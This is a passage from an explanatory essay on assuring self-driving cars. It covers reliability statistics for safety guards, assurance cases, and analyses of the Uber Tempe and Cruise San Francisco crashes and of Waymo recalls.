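This would improve on checking whether two detectors agree, because when both miss the lorry, the system could treat its unexpected disappearance as a sign of a fault. But it works only if the miss produces a large prediction error. If the system predicts raw camera images, an unexpected pedestrian should produce a large error, but a shadow or a puddle may too. If it predicts only a detector's list of objects, and the detector misses the pedestrian, a prediction of an empty road will match the list and produce no error.

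Strong expectations can also lead the system to dismiss a correct detection. Suppose the model puts the chance of a pedestrian on a stretch of motorway at 1 in 10,000, and a sensor then reports a pedestrian. If that report is 100 times more likely when someone is there than when nobody is, the chance of a pedestrian is still only about 1%. The calculation is correct, but a car that ignored any hazard with a probability below 50% would drive on. The car has to weigh the severity of a collision as well as its probability, and slow down even though there is probably no pedestrian.

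Tracking systems already show that prediction can combine sensors and smooth out noise. Bloomfield and Rushby's lorry example illustrates the full two-process design but is not a measured result. A test of the design would have to count how often objects that the detectors miss produce a surprise early enough for the car to respond, and how often harmless scenes also produce one.

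## How is confidence in a guarded system justified?

The most direct way to find out how often a guard fails is to place demands on it and count the failures. If a guard with a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of p faces n independent demands, the chance that it handles them all is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a pfd of 10⁻⁴, that chance falls to 5% after about 30,000 demands, so if a guard handles 30,000 in a row, engineers can claim with 95% confidence that its pfd is no worse than 10⁻⁴. The number of failure-free demands needed for this confidence is about 3/p, so a pfd of 10⁻⁶ takes about 3 million.

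Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that 95% confidence in a bound means a guard worse than the bound would have had at most a 5% chance of passing the test. It does not mean the guard has a 95% probability of meeting the bound, because that probability also depends on how good the guard was likely to be before the test.

Bloomfield and Rushby use a slightly different rule to reach their figure of 115,000 years. If a system has run for n hours without failing, and nothing else is known about it, it has about an even chance of running for another n hours without failing. Supporting a claim of one failure in a billion hours therefore takes about a billion hours of testing, which would take 1,000 copies running day and night more than a century. For 95% confidence in that rate, the test would have to be three times as long.

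### What counts as a test

These numbers hold only if the test demands are a random sample of the demands that occur in use. Suppose 1% of real demands occur in heavy rain at night, and the guard fails on 10% of those. Its probability of failure on demand (pfd) is then at least 10⁻³, but engineers who tested only in dry daylight might never see a failure.

Real demands are rare, so engineers have to stage most of them. At 100 a day on a test track, 30,000 demands take 300 days. A simulator is faster, but the result depends on how faithfully it reproduces the sensors and traffic.

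Someone must also judge each outcome correctly. If a guard brakes and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented one or may have been unnecessary. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, point out that analysts then have to reconstruct what would have happened without the intervention, including how other road users would have responded. The accuracy of that reconstruction depends on the model used to produce it.

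The records also need enough detail to distinguish false alarms from misses. In an example from Salako and Muhammad, a monitor makes 50,000 checks, with two false alarms and two misses. That is one error in 12,500 checks, but if only 200 of the checks called for an intervention, the monitor missed one in 100 of those. If the log recorded only four "failures" without their type, the miss rate could be anywhere from zero to 2%. Salako and Muhammad show that even cautious use of such coarse data can lead to dangerously optimistic claims.

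Finally, the system must stay the same while demands are being counted. If a guard fails once and engineers leave it unchanged, they need about 47,000 demands instead of 30,000 to support a probability of failure on demand of 10⁻⁴. If they repair the fault, they have a different guard, and strictly speaking the count starts again.

### A backup that may contain no faults

Some guards are simple enough that engineers can hope they contain no dangerous design faults. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) shows how to include that possibility in a reliability calculation. The work grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two protection systems, either of which can shut the reactor down. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, and its required probability of failure on demand (pfd) was 10⁻³.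 The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler.

Littlewood and Rushby call a channel "perfect" if it will never suffer a critical failure, however long it is in use. Nobody can be certain that a backup is perfect, so they assign a probability that it is imperfect. One can think of this probability as the share of backups with a critical fault among all those the same development process might have produced.

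Let p_A be the first channel's pfd and p_B the probability that the backup is imperfect. The argument then runs as follows:

- The system fails on a demand only if both channels fail on it.
- A perfect backup never fails, so the backup must be imperfect.
- Assume the worst about an imperfect backup, namely that it fails whenever the first channel does.
- The chance of system failure is then at most the chance that the first channel fails and the backup is imperfect.
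- The backup's imperfection is a fixed fact about its design and doesn't vary between demands. A failure of the first channel on one demand therefore doesn't change the chance that the backup is imperfect.

The bound is therefore p_A × p_B. With a pfd of 10⁻³ and a 1% chance of imperfection, it is 10⁻⁵.

Multiplying two pfds isn't legitimate in the same way, because both describe failures on particular demands, and a demand that is hard for one channel is often hard for the other. Here the third step already allows for the worst possible overlap, so no further correction for correlated failures is needed.

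An assessor's doubts about the two channels can still be linked. If the designers misunderstood what the reactor needs, both channels may be wrong. Littlewood and Rushby add a separate term, C, for such common causes:

P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × p_A × p_B

They suggest 10⁻⁵ for C, which is also the recommended limit for claims about common-cause faults in British civil nuclear systems. With the figures above, the total is about 2 × 10⁻⁵. Making either channel much better would hardly help, because C alone keeps the total above 10⁻⁵.

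A self-driving car's primary system works continuously, so the safety argument for its guard has to use rates. If the primary system creates a danger F times an hour and p_B is the probability that the guard is imperfect, danger gets past the guard at most M + F × p_B times an hour, where M accounts for failures in parts the two share, such as sensors. With one danger in 1,000 hours and a 1-in-1,000 chance that the guard is imperfect, F × p_B is 10⁻⁶ per hour.

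This is useful when developers retrain the AI. In simulations by Terrosi and colleagues, retraining changed the mix of demands and so the guard's measured pfd. Retraining can't change whether the guard is perfect, so engineers would have to re-estimate only F. But the average doesn't show that the whole fleet shares the same risk, because if the guard is faulty (the 1-in-1,000 chance), it is faulty in every car.

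### Spurious interventions and learned guards

A guard can also act when it shouldn't. Low demand rates don't reduce this risk, because a false alarm can happen in any hour of ordinary driving. Littlewood and Rushby therefore calculate it separately, multiplying the probability that the guard has a fault of this kind by the rate at which a guard with such a fault would act wrongly. If the probability is 10⁻³ and the rate is 10⁻³ per hour, the result is one spurious intervention per million hours, plus any caused by shared parts. They then weight the rate of each kind of failure by the harm it would do.

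A monitor can work exactly as its designers specified and still act at the wrong time if they chose a poor indicator of a fault. This happened in May 1997, when an American Airlines Airbus A300 stalled repeatedly. One of its monitors treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data and reset part of the electronics. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, and the reset blanked the pilots' main instruments while they were trying to recover.

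Littlewood and Rushby conclude that the match between a monitored property and the real danger is a matter of reliability, not perfection, because it varies from one demand to the next. Their argument therefore cannot be applied to a guard with learned perception. Whether the network detects a pedestrian depends on the scene, and nobody can credibly claim that it will never miss one. The argument multiplies the first channel's probability of failure on demand by the guard's probability of imperfection. If the probability of imperfection is close to 1, the product is about the same as if there were no guard. Engineers would have to go back to using both channels' probabilities of failure on demand, with an unknown correlation between their failures.

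A conventional guard has a milder form of the same problem. Even if its program is perfect, its lidar can miss a glass barrier. If r is the chance that the sensors miss the danger on a demand that the primary system has left to the guard, the rate of harm is at most F × (p_B + r), plus any contribution from shared parts. With F and p_B at 10⁻³ and r at 10⁻², this bound is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, and the sensors account for about 91% of it. The argument therefore suits a geofence better than a braking guard, because engineers can assure the geofence's position sensing.

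### Combining prior confidence with tests

Engineers need less testing to justify confidence in a system when they already have good reasons to trust it. Bayesian inference can combine that prior confidence with test results, but it normally requires a probability for every possible failure rate, and few engineers could justify that much detail. Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) needs only a statement they can defend, such as "we are 90% confident that the target has been met". It then uses the least favourable set of probabilities that fits the statement.

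Zhao and colleagues apply conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) to a company that wants its self-driving cars to be 100 times safer than human drivers, who had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in the United States in 2013. The company first has to show, with 95% confidence, that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers. Standard statistics require 275 million miles without a fatality. CBI requires 69 million if the company is already 90% confident that it has met its own target, and 476 million if it is only 10% confident.

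The least favourable case assigns the remaining 10% of doubt to the car being only just worse than human drivers, because that kind of unsafe car is the hardest to detect. Such a car would cover 69 million miles without a fatality about 47% of the time, compared with 99% for a car that met the target. Driving that distance without a fatality therefore cuts the doubt from 10% to 5%.

Most of the confidence existed before the first mile was driven, so the result is only as sound as the argument for the 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this argument could rest on simple safety channels that don't use machine learning and that engineers can verify.

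A single fatality greatly increases the mileage needed to support such a claim. Suppose the company, still with 90% prior confidence, wants to claim a rate of 4.12 fatalities per billion miles. By the same formula, it needs about 190 million miles if nobody dies, but 3.88 billion if one person does. After a death, the least favourable assumption is that a car meeting the target would almost never kill anyone, so the death is strong evidence that this car doesn't meet it.

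Changing the car also means driving many more miles to justify the safety claim again. If the old version has covered 69 million miles and engineers are 99% confident that the new one is no worse, they need another 19 million miles to claim that the new version, too, is at least as safe as human drivers. If they are only 80% confident, they need 170 million, more than the old version needed from scratch. That is a strong reason not to base a safety claim on a network that developers retrain every few weeks.

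### Bootstrapping and the first users

Bloomfield and Rushby use conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) to predict how long a system will keep running without a failure. If engineers are 95% confident that a system has no faults, and it then runs for n hours without failing, the chance that it fails in the next 10n hours is about 3.6% in the worst case. Under the even-odds rule, which assumes no prior knowledge, that chance would be about 91%.

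Bootstrapping repeats this step during service. A fleet may need to run for a billion hours over its lifetime, but a small first-year fleet might run for only 100,000, and 10,000 hours of testing are enough to support that. If the year passes without a failure, the fleet has 110,000 hours of experience, enough to support the next 1.1 million. At that rate of growth, five successful stages take the fleet past a billion hours. Salako and Muhammad describe a formal version by Bishop and colleagues, in which the evidence from each stage limits how far the operator may expand.

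Koopman, who helped propose micro-ODDs, objects to bootstrapping that relies only on tests and growing experience. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, he accepts bootstrapping that starts from justified prior confidence. They agree with him that early users bear more risk. In the example, the 3.6% is spread over 100,000 hours in the first stage and 1.1 million in the second, so the bound on average risk falls from 3.6 × 10⁻⁷ to 3.3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour.

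Bloomfield and Rushby reply that this is ethical as long as the risk is tolerable from the start and later experience only lowers the estimate. On these figures, the first-stage bound is close to the fatal-accident rate of human drivers in the United States, so the reply is reasonable for someone who would otherwise drive. It is weaker for pedestrians, who share the risk without choosing to be early users. It also depends on the 95%, because if the system does have a dangerous fault, the later, larger stages are likely to expose it when many more people are on board.

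Operators can limit the damage by investigating every failure and its precursors, as aviation does. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model in which finding and repairing faults makes a fleet much safer in the long run, even if some repairs are imperfect and the fleet keeps operating in the meantime.

### An assurance case for three layers

An assurance case sets out the reasons for trusting a system. It arranges them in a hierarchy of claims, with evidence at the bottom and an argument for each step. A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim or the step that leads to it.

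A hypothetical self-driving car has three layers: an AI primary system, an AI safety layer with different sensors and training data, and a conventional braking guard with its own lidar. It drives only on motorways with a central barrier, and only at speeds from which the guard can always stop it. The developers want to claim that it will have no more than one serious collision with an obstacle ahead in 10 million hours.

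Suppose developers want to show that a vehicle averages at most one collision of the kind its guard should prevent per 10 million hours of driving. Showing this directly with 95% confidence would take about 30 million hours without such a collision. The developers can instead show that the AI layers leave at most one situation in 1,000 hours where the guard must act (a demand), and that the guard fails on at most one demand in 10,000. Showing each with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 hours of driving without a demand and 30,000 staged demands without a failure. The 5% doubts about the two claims add up to 10%, so the combined confidence is at least 90%.

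| Claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The guard addresses the right hazards | Hazard analysis, studies of crashes and near misses | A hazard nobody listed, such as a load falling from a lorry |
| The guard fails on at most one demand in 10,000 | Proofs of its detection and stopping rules, verified code, sensor and brake tests, staged demands | An obstacle the lidar can't detect, worn brakes, an error in the specification |
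| The AI layers leave at most one demand in 1,000 hours | Logged driving, simulation, tests of both AI systems on the same difficult scenes | Retraining, unfamiliar weather, both systems missing the same objects |
| The two rates can be multiplied | Analysis of shared parts, tests using the demands the AI really leaves, control of software changes | A shared power supply, harder demands than in the tests, a way for the AI to bypass the guard |

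The safety claim depends on the guard, so the guard needs the strongest evidence. Experience in aviation suggests that its requirements deserve more attention than its code. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, report that no accident to a modern aircraft has resulted from software that failed to meet its safety requirements. They trace all modern aircraft failures to requirements that missed or misjudged a hazard. For example, a perfectly verified braking guard does not help if the danger is a car joining from a slip road and hitting the vehicle's side.

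The claim needed for the AI layers is much easier to support, because it is only that they rarely place demands on the guard. Nobody has to show that the layers are safe or estimate how much their diversity is worth. Bloomfield and Rushby consider modest confidence in this claim enough, because the guard remains if the claim is wrong. However, the guard doesn't fully compensate for such an error. If the AI layers place ten times as many demands on it as claimed, the hourly collision rate also rises tenfold, even though the guard performs exactly as promised.

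The last row is the easiest to overlook because it belongs to no single component. The guard's pfd must hold for the demands that the AI layers leave, not just for those staged on a track. The guard also has to be able to act. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Littlewood and Rushby recount that an independent computer monitored for low fuel, but another computer discarded its warning unless both main fuel computers had failed.

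Bloomfield and colleagues at the consultancy Adelard wrote a set of safety-case templates, including one for monitors. In that template, the argument for the environment, health and behaviour guards depends on detecting that the AI has become unreliable and then starting a recovery action. The backup in the three-layer case doesn't have to detect this, because it takes its own measurement of the distance to the obstacle. A network that confidently misses a stopped car could therefore defeat the argument for the monitor template's guards, but not the argument for the backup.

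The template is more explicit about how its claims combine. Its notation allows a "side claim" at each step, which states why the claims below are enough to support the one above. The monitor template includes a side claim that justifies the combination of guards, and the fourth row of the table is a claim of this kind. Bloomfield and colleagues also treat the learned sensor separately from the monitor. Their case for the sensor draws on real and simulated trials and on how its developers built it, and they add a template for later changes. These parts could supply the evidence for the AI layers' demand rate. Bloomfield and colleagues describe calculating overall confidence from such a structure as still a research topic, so in practice engineers often settle for judging that no serious defeater remains.

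### Checking the assumptions in service

Some defeaters appear only after deployment. A safety performance indicator (SPI) is a measurement with a threshold that shows whether a claim in the assurance case still holds. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a car that should stay at least a metre from pedestrians. If the car comes closer, something isn't working as intended, even if it hits no one. If one car does this often, its sensors may be dirty or faulty. If the whole fleet does, the design or the assurance case is probably wrong.

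For the three-layer car, the most useful indicator is the number of demands on the guard. Suppose 1,000 cars each drive eight hours a day. At one demand in 1,000 hours, the fleet should have about 56 a week. If an update doubled the rate, the weekly count would rise to about 112, far outside normal variation, and the operator would notice within days. A collision rate of one in 10 million hours would produce about one collision every three and a half years, too few to reveal a change in time.

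Other indicators can check the remaining assumptions:

- The distance left when the guard has stopped the car shows whether the brakes and the road match the stopping calculation.
- The range at which the lidar first detects ordinary traffic shows whether its detection range is shrinking.
- The number of spurious interventions shows whether operators may soon be tempted to disable the guard.
- The time spent outside the permitted conditions shows whether the evidence still applies.

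*CUBICS* (2026) proposes updating confidence separately for each type of driving situation, using tests, field data and near misses. This would keep thousands of hours without incident in good weather from hiding a problem in fog.

An operator who counts only the guard's interventions will miss the most dangerous change, which is one the guard can't detect. If the lidar can't pick up a new type of obstacle, the guard doesn't brake and the log shows no demand, so the intervention count may even improve. The operator therefore needs a second source, such as recordings from the AI layers' cameras, that reviewers can search for close calls where the guard should have acted.

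## What have accidents shown about layers of protection?

Accident investigations can also reveal dangers that a guard never detected. Investigators can use a car's recordings to work out what each layer detected, which layers could act, and what a missing layer might have done. The fatal Uber crash in Arizona and a later Cruise crash in San Francisco are documented at this level of detail. The recalls of 2025 and 2026 are documented in less detail, but they involve other kinds of hazard.

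### Tempe, March 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 with Uber's experimental driving system was travelling at about 45 mph (72 km/h) on a lit road in Tempe. A woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crossing. The car hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h) and killed her. A safety operator was in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. According to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, but never classified her as a pedestrian:

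| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
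| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its type and earlier positions. Whenever it reclassified an object, it discarded those positions. It treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane. The woman was walking steadily across the road, but the software kept discarding the positions that would have shown this.

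At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the woman. At 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and the software recognised an emergency. It then suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because false alarms might otherwise cause violent manoeuvres. During the delay, the software was supposed to check the hazard while the operator took over, but it did not alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, the car could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits. Uber had not designed the software to brake hard just to soften an impact, so it sounded an alarm and began to slow gently 0.2 seconds before the car hit the woman.

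The car covered almost 19 m during the delay. The police calculated that it could brake at 0.92 g on that road. If full braking had begun 0.3 seconds after the software recognised the emergency, the car would have hit her at about 31 km/h, with a quarter of the energy of the actual impact. Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, to 5 m/s³, so the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to reach the maximum the software allowed. With that limit in place, removing the delay would have reduced the impact speed only to about 56 km/h.

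### The guard that Uber switched off

The Volvo came with automatic emergency braking that could respond to pedestrians, but this feature switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brake module had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands.

Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system active, using 20 variations of the woman's speed and angle. The system began braking 1.4 seconds before the original moment of impact. In 17 variations the car avoided her, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph (16 km/h). Volvo ran the simulation itself and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. All 20 variations were of a single accident, so 17 out of 20 is not an estimate of how often the system works. However,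 the NTSB also cites a track test by Thatcham Research, a British organisation, in which the same model of Volvo either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed considerably before hitting it.

Volvo's system was a separate layer with its own sensors, and it had no one-second delay. It was not quite a conventional backup guard, though, because it had to recognise the woman with a camera.

Some of the other guards described earlier would not have helped. An action guard that used Uber's model of the road would have checked the car's plan against a stationary object or a bicycle in the next lane, and would have approved driving on. Perception Simplex would have stayed inactive, because it brakes only for obstacles that the primary system has missed entirely, and Uber's system had detected something where the woman was.

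A simpler guard that brakes for anything in the car's lane might just have stopped the car in time. The woman was partly in the lane 1.5 seconds before impact, when the car was about 28 m away. With a delay of 0.3 seconds and braking at 0.92 g, the car would have needed about 27 m to stop.

### The human supervisor

The operator was streaming a television programme on her phone. She looked down six seconds before the crash, looked up about one second before it and began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and respond. It named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors.

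The operator had looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads that evening. About five months earlier, Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one. Its cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the videos.

The operator's inattention doesn't fully explain the crash, because the layers depended on each other. Uber designed its software to hold back the brakes because it relied on the operator to act, while she had relaxed because the software usually drove well. The NTSB cites research showing that people are worse at noticing an automated system's failures when those failures are rare. In the simulations by Terrosi and colleagues, retraining the driving network left its guard with harder cases. When the guard is a person, better automation can also make that person less attentive.

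Uber resumed testing in December 2018 with the Volvo's braking switched on. It had changed the frequency of its own radars and worked with Volvo to decide which system's braking command should take priority, so the incompatibility was solvable. It also removed the one-second delay, kept an object's tracking history when its classification changed, let braking build up four times as fast and put a second person back in the car. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but it was testing at no more than 25 mph (40 km/h) on a one-mile loop.

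### San Francisco, October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi with nobody on board. The robotaxi hit her, ran over her and stopped. It then started moving again and dragged her about 6 m. She survived with severe injuries.

Cruise (2024) released an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a partly redacted technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) combined the two into one timeline. He advises readers to assume that both documents present Cruise as favourably as possible, because it commissioned them and wanted to regain public trust.

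The robotaxi had been tracking the woman for more than half a minute. As she crossed its lane against a red signal, it sped up from about 9 to 22 km/h because a learned model predicted that she would be out of the lane in time. She then stopped in the Nissan's lane. The robotaxi's predictions for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between them, but its software checked only for conflicts with the robotaxi's own path.

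After the Nissan hit the pedestrian, the robotaxi could no longer track her continuously. She entered its lane about 6.6 m ahead, 0.78 seconds before it hit her. Exponent calculated that the robotaxi could still have avoided her if it had begun braking at once. Its software sent the braking command only 0.25 seconds before impact, and the robotaxi hit her at about 30 km/h.

The software issued that command because it had detected that something occupied the space ahead, not because it recognized a person. By then it could classify her only intermittently. A guard that detects obstacles without identifying them works on the same principle. The braking began too late to prevent the impact, but it did stop the car.

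### The pullover

The robotaxi was stationary for about a twentieth of a second. It then began to pull over, a manoeuvre meant to reach a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that despite the name, the industry's definition requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash.

Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists three errors from Exponent's analysis that led the car to drive on after the collision. The system failed to detect the pedestrian's location, misjudged which part of the car had hit her and had the wrong position for the car. It recorded a side impact and responded accordingly.

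Cruise's cars could stop in several ways. According to Cruise, a car with a moderate fault would pull over, while one that had completely lost its main driving functions would stop quickly in its lane. Choosing the right stop requires a correct diagnosis, which after a collision depends on perception when it is least reliable. The car's body partly hid the woman from the lidar. A side camera showed her legs throughout, but the system detected them only briefly and did not classify or track them.

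The dragging ended because a wheel slipped. The woman's body was resisting the car's movement. The car sensed that it was not moving normally and slowed to a stop, without detecting that anyone was underneath. The pullover could otherwise have continued for up to 30 m. A check on the car's own motion, which does not depend on perceiving the street, therefore limited the harm when perception had failed.

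A remote assistance team connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over. Koopman argues that the car should have waited for them. Conventional engineering could provide a guard that keeps the car stationary after any significant contact until a person has checked the surroundings. This guard needs a sensor that registers a collision, but the car doesn't have to identify correctly what it hit. The robotaxi had registered the collision and misjudged only its type, so this rule would probably have prevented the dragging, though not the first impact.

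The drawback is that more cars would stay stopped in the road after minor bumps. Koopman suspects that earlier criticism of robotaxis for blocking traffic may have encouraged Cruise to clear the lane quickly. Exponent identified no hardware or software failure, so a second copy of the same system would probably have made the same mistake.

### Water, barriers and rules

In 2026 Waymo recalled 3,791 robotaxis because they might slow down for standing water on faster roads and then drive into it. WPXI's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026) describes two incidents in San Antonio that April, both involving empty cars. Crews pulled one car from high water. Floodwater swept the other away, and recovering it took four days.

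In this case perception worked. According to IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* (2026), the regulator found that the software detected the hazard and slowed the car but let it continue. An action guard that shared the car's model could have helped, because the model already included the water and the guard needed only a rule against entering it. A lidar guard would probably not have reacted, since the depth clustering algorithm treats a level surface as road.

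As an immediate remedy, Waymo narrowed the operational design domain by tightening weather limits, changing its maps and restricting access to areas prone to flash floods. This resembles a geofence, and it works even if a car misjudges a particular stretch of water. But it removes the service from those areas, and someone must know in advance where water will collect.

Waymo recalled 1,212 cars in 2025 after minor crashes with obstacles in the road, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026). Federal investigators have also examined Waymo collisions with roadway barriers, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo recalls its fleet of robotaxis*. A stationary barrier should be the easiest case for a conventional guard, but a chain or a thin bar across the road may be harder to detect than solid concrete. Lidar beams spread apart with distance, so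 a thin object could lie between two of them.

In other cases there was nothing for the car to hit. ConsumerAffairs reports that investigators also looked at Waymo cars that illegally passed stopped school buses. The law requires traffic to stop because a child may step out from in front of the bus, but a braking guard responds only once the child appears, which may be too late. To obey the law, the car has to recognise a school bus and its signals, which normally requires learned perception.

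Closed roads are similar, because an empty closed lane contains no obstacle until the car reaches the workers or their equipment. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes cars driving past signs that said a ramp was closed. In November 2026 Waymo issued two more recalls on the same day, covering all 4,488 of its cars. One was for entering closed freeway lanes and the other for failing to stay stopped when police signalled by hand (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

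Road authorities could make some of these hazards easier to guard against by promptly publishing each closure as map coordinates. A geofence could then keep cars out without the cars having to read a sign. Cars would still need perception or a remote operator to interpret a police officer's gestures.

### When stopping is the hazard

The recall over police signals concerned cars that moved when they should have stayed still, but stopping can also cause harm. During power outages in San Francisco in December 2025, robotaxis stopped in traffic and caused gridlock, according to IBTimes UK. WPXI reports that Waymo cars stalled on a flooded street in Austin and other drivers had to go around them.

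One cause can stop many cars at once, even if an isolated stop may be harmless. Suppose each of 1,000 robotaxis stops and needs help once every 1,000 hours. If the stops are unrelated, the remote team handles about one stop an hour. If a power cut puts out the traffic lights and a fifth of the cars stop, 200 need help within minutes, when the police and fire service are also busy. A safety argument that considers one car at a time would not cover such a surge.

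Emergency crews in San Francisco had trouble with robotaxis well before the dragging, and Koopman refers to numerous incidents in which Cruise cars interfered with responders. In August 2023 a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, injuring the robotaxi's passenger, and the state's motor vehicle department asked the company to scale back its operations. Koopman argues that a safety driver could have avoided or shortened many of the blockages. If a car has no safety driver, somebody outside it has to be able to move it quickly.

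At the scene of the October crash, responders asked Cruise's remote team to keep the robotaxi still while they freed the woman from under it. No fixed fallback is safe both when a fire engine needs to get past and when a person is trapped under a wheel, because the car has to move in the first case and stay still in the second.

### How little these cases reveal about rates

These events don't show how often a layer fails, because investigators study crashes, in which the layers have failed to prevent harm. If a guard handles 999 of 1,000 demands, the accident report describes the one it missed, and the other 999 may appear only in the company's logs.

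Even when the distance driven is known, one accident gives only a very rough estimate of the accident rate. Cruise described the October crash as the first pedestrian injury involving one of its cars in more than five million miles. For one event in five million miles, the 95% confidence interval runs from about one per 200 million miles to one per 900,000, a more than 200-fold range.

Uber's earlier record gave little warning either. The NTSB found that its test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves in the 18 months before the Tempe crash. In 33 of them another vehicle hit the Uber car, and in two a pedestrian vandalised a stopped car. The Uber car hit something in only two, a bent bollard in one and, after the operator swerved, a parked car in the other. The fleet had also driven the route of the fatal crash about 50,000 times.

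Recall figures can be misleading in a different way. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) reports that regulators estimated a 100% defect rate among the cars recalled over flooding, meaning that every car had the faulty software, not that every car would drive into a flood. To estimate that risk, we would need to know how often the cars met a flooded road and how often they stopped. Waymo's figure of more than half a million trips a week doesn't help, because presumably almost none of those trips met a flooded road.

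## Could AI perception be trusted without a conventional guard?

Accident reports concentrate on the moments when a car's layers failed, so anyone who wants to trust learned perception without a conventional guard has to argue from the times the perception worked and from how its developers built and tested it. Bloomfield and Rushby call this the trustworthiness perspective, and they call their own guard-based approach the dependability perspective.

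They treat the two views as ends of a spectrum. A design's place on it depends on how much assurance "credit" it takes for its AI, meaning how far its safety argument relies on the AI being as good as its developers believe. Safety engineers faced a similar choice with bought-in software of unknown origin, and usually gave it little or no credit.

### The case for assuring the AI itself

A guard without AI can't read a police officer's gestures, recognise a school bus or judge whether a crossing car will give way. For those hazards the car depends on learned perception, whatever is claimed in the safety argument. It still depends on the network if nobody assesses it, so somebody ought to find out how well the network works.

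Some of the difficulty also has little to do with machine learning. In *Safe AI*, Rueß and Burton (2022) separate problems that come from the task, such as an environment nobody can fully specify, from problems that come from the technique, such as a network's sensitivity to small changes in its input. A conventional guard avoids most of the problems with the technique but still faces those that come from the task. For example, the designers of a lidar guard had to think of fog, glass and holes in the road, and they may have missed something.

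The case for trusting AI perception without a conventional guard rests partly on a development method. Engineers specify what the network must achieve, collect suitable data, train the network, test it on data not used in training, and monitor it in use. One version of this method is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), from the University of York. It has six stages, each ending in an argument, and calls for 34 pieces of evidence.

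### SMIRK

SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs only in a simulator. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues published a complete AMLAS safety case for its learned part in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022). They also published the code and 185 GB of images, so outsiders can check the claims.

The safety case is large even though its operational design domain is deliberately tiny. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road, in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who is upright and moves in a straight line at constant speed.

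The car's radar tracks objects and calculates the time to collision. If that falls below four seconds, a neural network called YOLOv5 looks for a pedestrian in the latest camera image. If it finds one, a second network, the anomaly detector, checks whether the image resembles the training data, and a few hand-written rules reject physically implausible detections, such as a flying pedestrian. The car brakes at full power only if the detection passes these checks. The developers call the anomaly detector and the rules a "safety cage".

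Unlike most guards in earlier sections, this cage can stop the car from braking but can never make it brake. The developers wanted it to prevent "ghost braking", where the car brakes because the network mistakes some other object for a person. They rated a missed pedestrian as the more severe hazard, but judged that the driver could control it by braking, whereas a driver could do almost nothing about a false emergency stop. SMIRK's safety case therefore relies on an attentive driver, which a robotaxi doesn't have.

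The data came from 4,928 simulated scenarios with pedestrians and 100 with simple shapes such as cones and cubes. The developers kept the figures separate, training the network on three adults and reserving three others for the final check: a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker. On those reserved images the results were:

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With safety cage |
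|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% or 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector alone gave too many false detections, and adding the cage fixed that. Borg and colleagues conclude that the complete component meets every requirement, but the last row is doubtful. The written requirement allows more than one miss in at most 1% of sequences, while the paper judges the results against a limit of 3%. The complete component meets only the 3% limit.

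### The construction worker

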